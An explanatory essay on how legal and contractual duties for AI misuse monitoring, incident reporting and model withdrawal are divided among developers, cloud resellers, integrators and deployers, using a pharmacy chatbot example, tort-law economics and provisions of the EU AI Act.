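# Dividing safety duties among AI model developers, resellers and downstream integrators

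## The companies between a model and its users

An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to recognise patterns, make predictions or produce text, images and code. Before people can use it, somebody has to run it on servers, sell access to it and build it into a product such as a chatbot or a writing assistant. Some companies do all of this themselves. Often, one company trains the model, another resells access to it, and a third builds it into a product that a fourth buys. Somebody in that chain has to watch for misuse, report accidents, and withdraw the model or cut off a customer when the danger is too great. Laws and contracts divide these duties in ways that are still unsettled, and a duty can easily fall to a company that lacks the information or power to carry it out.

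The chain is large and poorly documented. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chipmakers and investors to firms that build applications. The figure is rough. Excluding organisations that appear fewer than three times reduces it to about 4,500, but the search probably missed many small resellers and product makers because it started from 36 large model companies and could not include private contracts.

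### Who supplies what

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, trains a model and is the first to supply it. A reseller sells other companies direct access to a developer's model. The best-known resellers are cloud platforms, which rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI alongside Amazon's own through its Amazon Bedrock service. A gateway is a reseller that routes requests to several developers' models through one interface, so customers can switch models without rebuilding their software. Smaller companies also buy access and resell it.

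A modifier changes a model that another company trained, and an integrator builds a model into its own product or service. *Unpacking the AI Stack*, from the software trade association BSA, gives the example of a retailer's chatbot that explains the refund policy and resolves problems with orders. An integrator that also adjusts the model to handle the retailer's line of business better is a modifier too. A deployer uses a finished product in its own work, as a bank does when it uses an AI system to decide on loans. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model.

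Writers use different terms for these companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model and "user" for the firm that puts it to work. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the firm that puts the model to work is the "deployer", the developer is the model's "provider", and an integrator is a "downstream provider". A "distributor" is a company, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI *system* available on the EU market. A system is the complete product, including the model, so a cloud platform that sells only access to a model does not clearly fit this definition. Such a platform is also missing from the tiers that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds in the Act: model providers, system providers and deployers. This omission is awkward because the reseller may be the only company besides the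 integrator that holds a record of what users typed.

One company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. Amazon trains models and resells its competitors' models. A deployer that fine-tunes a model also becomes a developer of sorts, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). So any account of Amazon's duties needs to specify the model and the sale.

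Bargaining power is also uneven along the chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that small firms serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk they pass on. They may also find it hard to switch suppliers, because software built around one model's quirks is costly to move to another, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). This weakens an integrator's bargaining position when it wants better safety information from its supplier.

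### Hosted models, open weights and fine-tuning

Companies usually reach a model through an application programming interface, or API. The integrator's software sends a request over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns the answer. Each request carries credentials that identify the account that pays for it. That account normally belongs to the integrator, so the credentials do not identify the person who typed the question. A hosted model is one that runs this way, on servers that its developer or a reseller controls. Whoever runs the servers can refuse a request, keep a copy of it or close the account.

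A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer receives no requests from those machines and cannot take the copies back. Cloud companies also host open-weight models. Customers have been able to adapt OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Qwen models on Amazon's servers since February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). Amazon has a host's powers over the models on its servers, even though their developers do not. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an auditor may inspect an open model thoroughly and still know nothing about the filters, databases and other software around it in a product.

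Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of specialist examples, to adapt its parameters to a particular task. For hosted models, the upstream company supplies the model and computing power, while the customer supplies data and expertise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models in this way on their own legal data. The customer then rents the fine-tuned model as an online service.

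The modifier therefore depends on the companies above it. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. A reseller may keep a different timetable. In davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft extended fine-tuning of these two older OpenAI models for current customers and referred to its earlier promise to keep fine-tuned versions running after retirement. However, fine-tuning of closed models is getting harder to buy. OpenAI has closed its self-serve programme to new customers and will accept no new jobs from existing ones from 6 January 2027. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

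The company that bills customers for a model may not be the one that can read their requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways that AWS sells Anthropic's Claude models. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and processes what customers send, while Amazon checks their credentials and bills them. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and processes the data.

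Even within Bedrock, the arrangement has changed. Prompts to earlier Claude models had stayed inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and the model's outputs with Anthropic, which required human review and 30 days' retention. By late November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon was sharing no such content with developers. It kept the content for up to 30 days and could review it itself, because Anthropic still made human review a condition of access. At least on paper, the job of reading suspicious requests had passed from developer to reseller. Who sees users' content depends heavily on what the companies agree, and can change even when the model does not.

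### The three duties and their legal force

Misuse monitoring means examining requests, outputs and accounts for signs of prohibited or harmful use. It is narrower than "post-market monitoring" under the EU AI Act, in which the provider of an AI system gathers information from the system's use to find out whether it needs correcting. For example, post-market monitoring covers a chatbot that misreads honest questions, even though nobody has misused it.

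Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another company in the chain, about an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. Each law draws the line in its own place. A "serious incident" in the EU AI Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
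- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss falls outside that wording.

Withdrawal means stopping further supply of a model or product. Recall goes further by retrieving, disabling or correcting what customers already have. The difference matters little for a hosted model, because switching off the servers does both. It matters much more for an open-weight model, because existing copies keep working after the developer takes down the download page. Termination ends one customer's access and leaves the model available to everyone else.

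Any of these duties can rest on public law, a contract, or the prospect of paying damages. Legislation imposes public-law duties on whichever company holds a given role, and an authority enforces them with orders or fines. The company can hire somebody else to do the work, but it normally remains answerable to the authority.

A contractual duty is a promise to a business partner. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for instance, customers are responsible for what they and their end users put into the service and generate with it. Amazon may ask customers to explain suspicious activity and may suspend those who break the terms or do not reply. Someone injured by that activity is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

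Liability for damages arises after the harm, when a court orders a company to compensate the injured person. It does not require any particular monitoring in advance, although a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to monitor. Contractual duties, statutory duties and liability for damages overlap only in part. A company may break its contract with a reseller without breaking any statute, and it may owe a patient damages even if it complied with every statute.

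### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and does not publish the weights. A cloud reseller runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A software company buys that access, fine-tunes the model on pharmacists' answers and medicine leaflets, and builds a chatbot for pharmacies. This company is both a modifier and an integrator. A pharmacy chain that licenses the chatbot for its website is the deployer, and the people who type questions there are the end users.

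In case A, a user words a series of questions to get around the model's safeguards and obtains dangerous chemical advice. In case B, which involves no misuse, a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, the chatbot gives a wrong dose, and the patient takes that dose and falls seriously ill.

The table shows what each company can typically see and do in this arrangement. It includes a gateway, in case the chatbot company buys its access through one.

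| | Developer | Cloud reseller | Gateway | Chatbot company (modifier and integrator) | Pharmacy chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees prompts and outputs** | Only if the reseller shares them | Yes, if its settings allow storage or review | Yes, as they pass through | Yes | If the chatbot company gives it the logs |
| **Sees account identity** | Its direct customers | The chatbot company, or the gateway | The chatbot company | The pharmacy chain, and users who log in | Often the patient by name |
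| **Knows the context of use** | Very little | Little | Little | The intended use | The actual use |
| **Learns of harm to people** | From reports passed up to it, or the press | From complaints | Rarely | From the pharmacy chain | Usually before the others |
| **Can block a request** | By training the model to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with controls in the product |
| **Can suspend an account** | The reseller's | The chatbot company's, or the gateway's | The chatbot company's | The pharmacy chain's, or one user's | One user's |
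| **Can change the model** | Yes | Only by offering another | Only by routing to another | Yes, by fine-tuning | No |
| **Can stop the product** | Indirectly, by withdrawing the model | Indirectly, by cutting off access | Indirectly, by cutting off access | Yes | On its own website |

If the developer ran the servers itself, it would gain most of the reseller's ability to see and control how the model is used. If the chatbot company instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, the developer could not see any requests and could block them only through refusals it had trained into the model beforehand.

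In case A the warning sign is in the text of the questions, so a company that reads them might catch it. The developer probably knows best what an attack on its model looks like, but here it receives no prompts. The reseller may have the prompts, but they all come from one account, the chatbot company's. Closing that account to stop one person would shut off the chatbot in every pharmacy. Only the chatbot company or the pharmacy chain can single that person out, and only if users have to log in.

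Suppose the police find the chemical advice on somebody's computer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the difficulty for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The model's host sees only requests and accounts, and investigators see only what happens in the outside world, so neither can connect the two alone. The developer can still help in advance by making the model itself refuse prohibited content, which *Regulating AI Agents* argues is more reliable than safeguards that each product maker has to build again. Under the EU definition, case A does not become a serious incident until the advice leads to one of the listed harms.

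Case B meets the definition once the patient is seriously ill, but the text of the conversation shows little sign of the problem. A reseller's filter would treat a question about a dose and an answer containing a number as ordinary. The pharmacy chain may know the patient's age and other medicines, and it will probably hear the complaint, but it cannot see why the chatbot went wrong. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* describes the same split, in which developers know how they built the model, integrators know what they changed, and deployers know how they use the product. BSA has an interest in this account, since it argues for duties no heavier than each company's role. Academic lawyers give much the same account, but with funding from Microsoft.

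Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the firm that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons, may not know that they have created a risk, or may create one only when their products are combined. The last case is the hardest to deal with. The base model and the leaflets might both be correct about doses, while the fine-tuned chatbot applies an adult dose to a child. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace chatbot that turns an employee's remark about feeling overwhelmed into a formal mental health report. The remark passes through a message database, a crisis detector and a language model, and no single component plainly fails.

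Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on one company would make it answer for things it neither knows nor controls, but they would still hold the firm that uses the system primarily responsible. NTIA concluded that information about intended uses should go down the supply chain and information about actual effects should come back up. In case B, the pharmacy chain has to report the wrong dose to the chatbot company, which has to pass the report to the reseller and the developer, before anyone can check whether the fault lies in the base model and whether other products share it.

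## Economic and ethical tests for assigning a duty

Several companies could have prevented the wrong dose in case B, so a court or legislature needs a reason to hold one or more of them responsible. Economists who study accident law look for the division of duties that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Lawyers and ethicists also ask who controls a risk, who could have foreseen it and who profits from it. These tests often identify the same company. They help least when two companies can each remove only part of a danger.

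### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand formula

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it for the least money. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, explain the appeal of this rule. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and if only one company expects to pay, nobody wastes money on a second precaution. One of their examples is two bystanders on opposite banks of a river where someone is drowning and only one rescuer is needed.

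The Hand formula tests whether a party was careless. It comes from a 1947 US case, which Feldman and Frost (1998) recount in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*. The defendants adjusted a barge's mooring lines badly in New York Harbor while nobody was on board. The barge drifted away, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand found the barge's owner negligent too, because an attendant would have cost less than the expected losses without one. In his notation, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out that P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident, since few precautions remove a risk completely.

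The two tests can disagree even when one precaution is enough to prevent the accident. In Feldman and Frost's example, the expected loss is $100. The defendant could prevent the accident for $30, and the injured party could prevent it for $25. The defendant is liable under the Hand formula, so it spends $30 to prevent an accident the injured party could have prevented for $5 less.

Assigning a duty is harder when two precautions depend on each other. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, imagine two manufacturers whose components go into one product. A defect in either component can cause harm, and the expected harm is 80 when neither manufacturer takes care, 70 when one does and 50 when both do. If care costs each of them 12, a manufacturer acting alone would spend 12 to save 10, so neither is negligent under the Hand formula. Yet together they would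 spend 24 to save 30. Looking for the cheapest cost avoider does not help either, because their costs are equal and neither should act alone.

Case B resembles this product because an error in either the base model or the fine-tuning can produce a wrong dose. In case A, the dangerous chemical advice reaches the user only if both the developer's training and the chatbot company's filter fail. Each safeguard is worth less once the other exists, so economists would call them substitutes, but both may still be worth paying for.

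### A worked example

Suppose that a chatbot with no precautions causes expected harm of 100, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The developer can spend 15 on precautions to remove 40% of the remaining harm, and the integrator can spend 10 to remove 50% of it.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
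| Developer only | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Integrator only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The integrator is the cheapest cost avoider because it can remove more harm for less money. But if the developer spent a further 15, it would remove another 20 of harm, so the best result comes from giving both companies a duty.

Suppose the integrator alone is liable. It would pay 100 for harm if it took no precautions, but spending 10 on precautions would reduce the harm to 50, so it takes them. The developer does nothing because it pays for none of the harm, and the total cost is 60. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that where several parties can each reduce a risk, exempting one of them from liability can lead that party to invest too little in reducing it.

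Splitting the damages equally exposes both companies to liability but still leads to a total cost of 60. The integrator takes care whatever the developer does, because care lowers its bill from 50 to 35 (10 for care and 25 in damages) if the developer is careless, and from 30 to 25 if the developer is careful. Knowing this, the developer does nothing, because it would pay 30 if it took care and only 25 if it didn't. It would bear the full cost of its care but get only half the benefit.

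Now suppose each company has a legal duty to take care. A company that complies pays no damages, and one that is careless while the other complies pays the whole loss. If the other complies, the developer must choose between paying 15 for care and 50 in damages, and the integrator between 10 and 60. Both therefore take care, and the total falls to 55. They would not both be careless either, because however a court divided the loss of 100, at least one of them would pay more than its care costs and would do better to comply. The other would then face the whole loss.

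*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) gives a general version of this argument, assuming that courts set the required care at the best level. The result depends on the careless company paying the full extra cost that its carelessness causes. If the developer had to pay only half of the extra 20, it would save 15 by being careless and pay 10.

Guttel and Leshem show that when companies must pay for harm regardless of fault, dividing the loss according to how careless each was can lead them to take too little care or too much. Suppose a product does harm only if both components fail, with expected harm of 40, 20 or 10 depending on whether neither, one or both manufacturers take care. If care costs each manufacturer 9, both should take it. But a manufacturer with a careful partner pays 14 in total if it takes care and about 13.3 if it does not. Where either defect is enough to cause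 harm, the manufacturers may instead spend too much on care as each tries to reduce its share of the loss. If care costs 16 each, for example, they spend 32 to reduce expected harm by 30.

A duty of care has its own drawbacks. A court has to know that the developer can prevent 20 of harm by spending 15. And when both companies comply, patients bear the remaining harm of 30, whereas an integrator liable for everything would have compensated them. The sum of 55 is the same whoever bears it. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* questions the use of sums because there are other ways to compare people's interests when burdens and losses fall on different people.

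The example also assumes that the companies cannot make a deal. An integrator that is solely liable gains 20 from the developer's care, so it could offer the developer between 15 and 20 and reach 55 without a duty on the developer. Feldman and Frost note that such side payments would make the outcome efficient under any liability rule. This matters here because AI companies already have contracts with each other, unlike strangers whose boats collide. The point is weaker where a small integrator buys on standard terms and cannot check what the developer has done. It is also weaker because a developer's care benefits all its customers, and each would prefer that another paid for it.

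Companies may also not know each other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that both may then take too little care, even when only one needs to act, because each company's care also protects the other from liability. They find that fines for careless conduct work better than damages because a company pays the fine whether or not an accident follows. However, they assume an ideal regulator that the companies cannot influence.

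### When the integrator cannot pay

Suppose the integrator has assets of only 8. It cannot lose more than that in any accident, so it will not spend 10 to avoid one. The next table compares the total cost under each rule, assuming the companies make no side payments.

| Rule | Both companies can pay | Integrator has assets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays for all harm | 60 | 100 |
| Developer pays for all harm | 75 | 75 |
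| Equal split | 60 | 75 |
| Duty of care on each, with a careless company paying the whole loss | 55 | 75 |

Making only the integrator liable now produces no care. Under the other rules the developer still takes care, but a duty of care leaves patients with little compensation for their expected harm of 60, because the developer has complied and owes nothing, and the integrator can pay at most 8.

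Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, taken from the economist Steven Shavell, to companies that sell legal help from AI. Many of these companies are young and have little money, while a client who loses a case because of bad advice can lose a great deal. A start-up selling a medical chatbot could easily be in the same position.

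In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted some of the blame from AI systems to their users. If real juries do the same, an injured person may win a judgment but collect only part of it, because users usually have less money than deployers.

Joint and several liability makes the richer company cover the poorer one's share, which helps only if the richer company can afford to pay it. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one company's insolvency raises the other's bill so much that it too behaves as if it had nothing to lose. The largest developers could probably pay most such bills, but a mid-sized modifier might not be able to.

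To get back to 55, someone has to make sure the integrator takes care before the accident. A regulator could inspect the product or require insurance. A developer liable for all harm would also have a reason to act, since paying the integrator's 10 would prevent another 30 of harm. The developer could instead make care a condition of access to the model.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator that sets a minimum standard in advance still has to decide which company must meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this choice as a game between a developer and a modifier, which they call a specialist. The game runs in this order:

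1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that.
4. The specialist can make the model safer, but not less safe, and pays for the improvement.
5. The companies share the revenue from the finished product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution. Both companies know this in advance and comply with the minimum.

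Take an equal split of revenue and set the other constants to 1. If the developer brings safety to *s* and the specialist raises it to *t*, their profits are:

- developer: *t*/2 − *s*²
- specialist: *t*/2 − (*t* − *s*)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. The developer has no reason to contribute less, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the less safe product would bring in less money.

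Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, when the market already reaches 0.50 without the rule. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the law obliges the specialist to reach 0.49 by itself. Safety therefore drops to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, which is still better for the specialist than walking away.

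That loss is small, but by the same formulas, a weaker minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, in this simple version, some weak minimum reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Setting safety minimums for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Even without regulation, both would have preferred this outcome, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

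The economic model leaves out injured people, liability and competition between specialists. It also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, a chatbot company can add a filter but may be unable to make up for dangerous knowledge that the developer left in a hosted AI model.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result by modelling one developer that serves several competing companies, which bear the cost of accidents. In this model, a weak safety minimum for the downstream companies has no effect, and a stricter one raises safety. The two papers differ in how a downstream company responds to a less safe AI model. In the unregulated game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same amount of safety regardless, so a developer that cuts back loses revenue. In Tsoy's model, each downstream company has a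 safety target and makes up any shortfall, so a legal minimum below that target gives the developer no new reason to cut back. Neither paper shows which response is more common among real AI companies.

Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little, because it negotiates its fee with each customer separately and does not capture the full benefit of a safer model. The customers would gain as a group by paying for more safety. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. It also shows that very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. But in both Tsoy's model and the simple game, a moderate minimum safety standard for the developer does not make the final product less safe. This conclusion is better supported than the claim that weak downstream rules backfire.

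### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann (2026) proposes four criteria for dividing duties in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, two of which are control and foreseeability. Under the first, the more a company controls the AI's design or operation, the more it should do to prevent harm. The developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, while the deployer controls who uses the product and whether a person checks its answers. Under the second, whoever can reasonably anticipate a risk is responsible for it. A developer can foresee that people might use its model to write malware, and a hospital can foresee that doctors might trust a diagnostic tool too much.

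Under the benefit criterion, which follows the polluter-pays principle, companies that profit from AI should bear a proportionate share of the burden. A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings checking the system. The capability criterion covers expertise, money and technical access. A developer is better able to stop a model from revealing personal data in its training set, while a hospital can test a tool on its own patients' records.

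BSA reaches similar conclusions and gives three reasons for matching duties to roles: companies would not have to do things outside their control, the company best placed to deal with a risk would have to deal with it, and the rules would be workable. It cites privacy law as a precedent, since many privacy laws distinguish a "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

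BSA's reasons overlap with control, foreseeability and capability, but they don't include benefit. A developer that earns money from every use of its model but sees none of the conversations would therefore owe little under BSA's approach and more under Teichmann's. Benefit is also relevant to who should pay for the harm of 30 that remains after everyone has taken care, which the worked example left open. A company that profits from the chatbot has a weaker case for leaving that loss with patients.

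Teichmann expects the criteria to work together, but does not rank them for cases where they conflict. When it is unclear whether a modifier or the original developer should fix a fault, he would ask who controls that aspect of the model and can correct it. In case B these could be different companies, because the chatbot company controls the fine-tuning but perhaps only the developer has the expertise to find out why fine-tuning disturbed the doses. Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Teichmann defends lighter duties for their developers, arguing that they no longer control how people use the model. But these developers chose to give up that control and could foresee some of the ways people would use the model.

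### Can upstream companies shed their duties?

The main objection to role-based rules, which BSA does not address, is that companies partly choose their own roles. If a duty falls on whoever has the relevant information, a developer can escape it by arranging not to receive that information. The 2026 changes to Claude on Amazon Bedrock show how easily this can happen, whatever the companies' motives. The reseller took over the review of customers' prompts, but another contract might leave it to nobody. Duties that move down the chain may also fall on small firms that, as Brown warned, lack the power or access to deal with the risks.

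Supporters of role-based duties rightly reply that a role can carry heavy duties. Only the developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or test it before release, so a role-based law can require both. Teichmann himself favours duties on developers, partly to stop them from pushing all the compliance costs downstream. But he warns that if the developer held all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because the developer had certified it. In the worked example, developer-only liability also costs more than integrator-only liability, at 75 compared with 60.

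The law can also classify a company by what it does, regardless of the label in its contract. EU data protection law already treats a processor as a controller if it starts to decide the purposes and means of processing. Brown recommends that regulators require companies to pass critical information along the supply chain, which would make it harder for any of them to plead ignorance.

Still, a rule based only on what a company knows would reward one that deliberately avoided learning about a risk. A better rule would count the cost of finding out as part of the cost of care. That cost may be low for a developer that runs its own servers and already stores the prompts. A developer that releases its weights has most of its opportunity to learn about a danger before release.

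## When modifying or rebranding a model transfers the developer's duties

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI product, and a company can become the provider of something that another company made. Article 25 covers how this happens with complete AI systems in high-risk uses, while separate European Commission guidelines cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A company that fine-tunes a model for a high-risk use may therefore take on all the provider's duties for the system without taking on any for the model.

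### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under other EU safety law. Many medical devices need such an assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

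The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of some other system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

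Suppose the pharmacy chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The software company that built it is the provider. If the pharmacy chain then puts its own name on the chatbot, the chain becomes the provider, even though it cannot change the model and has little idea how it works. Article 25 leaves room for a contract that gives the duties back to the software company. It makes no such allowance for a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. (Branding can also make a seller liable for damages, under separate rules on product liability.)

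A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the tool with attendance records to decide which employees to promote, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. Those changes probably make the retailer the provider. The outcome is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

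The first provider can influence when its duties pass to someone else, because the transfer depends on which changes it planned for in the original assessment. It stays responsible when customers make those changes, so the fewer it plans for, the more likely its customers are to become providers by accident.

The rule also works badly when systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate, but the alarms may now work worse because their vendor tested them on the old scores. Patients may be less safe, yet no duties transfer because nobody has made a substantial modification.

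A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, without modifying the model, as when it uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for filtering CVs. It is less clear, according to CERRE, whether the same applies when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise and compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. Its corporate members would benefit from a high threshold, but the question is still hard to settle because a general-purpose system has no original assessment to compare the new use with.

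### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 25 has specified that, where relevant, the original provider must:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and failure modes
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

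The original provider escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act does not specify where this restriction should appear or whether the provider must support it with technical barriers. A line in the terms of use might be enough. A customer that makes the system high-risk anyway takes on the full duties of a provider, with no right to the documents or test access it needs to carry them out. The original provider may not find out, because the Act does not appear to require the customer to report the change.

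These duties fall on the company that first supplied the *system*. Paragraph 4 of the same article covers a developer that sells only a model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended paragraph lists AI models among those parts.

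Paragraph 4 has no opt-out, so CERRE asks whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use might still owe help when its product ends up inside a high-risk system. The wording seems to give a model developer a weaker excuse for not helping than the maker of a complete system. But the developer could refuse to sign an agreement for a use it prohibits, and the integrator would then have to find another model.

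Written agreements also depend on the companies dealing with each other directly. The chatbot company may have a contract only with a gateway, which buys from a cloud platform, which buys from the developer. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) accepts that a provider may be unable to identify every supplier above it, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes passing information through existing contracts and giving the most sensitive material only to regulators. Resellers would then have to pass on documents about models they did not build.

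Open-weight models are harder still, because paragraph 4 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Those suppliers can hardly make a written agreement with everyone who downloads an open-weight model, unless the licence can serve as one.

None of these duties applies yet, because the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply to the sensitive purposes from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

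### What model developers must already tell integrators

Integrators do not have to wait for all of this information. Article 53 has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 53(1)(b), a developer must write documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their systems, and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must hand it over proactively. It covers:

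- the tasks the model is meant for and the developer's acceptable use policy
- technical specifications, such as the architecture, number of parameters and formats of inputs and outputs
- instructions for integration, including the infrastructure and tools required
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected it

The documents should help the chatbot company understand what the model can and cannot do. They do not give the company the test access that Article 25 requires a system's original provider to offer, and they cannot describe a problem that appears only after fine-tuning on medicine leaflets.

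Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to meet this definition if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The documents go only downstream. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not require a modifier to tell the developer what it has changed.

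### The one-third rule

The Act is vague about whether someone who modifies a model becomes a model provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the uncertainty to two passages. An introductory recital recognises that companies may fine-tune a general-purpose model "into new models", and Article 3 makes whoever develops and markets such a model its provider, but the Act does not specify how much change makes a model new.

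Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

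Take a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

- original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- one-third line: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

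The fine-tuning job is 50,000 times too small to make the modifier a provider. The modifier would have to train the model on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which few companies could afford.

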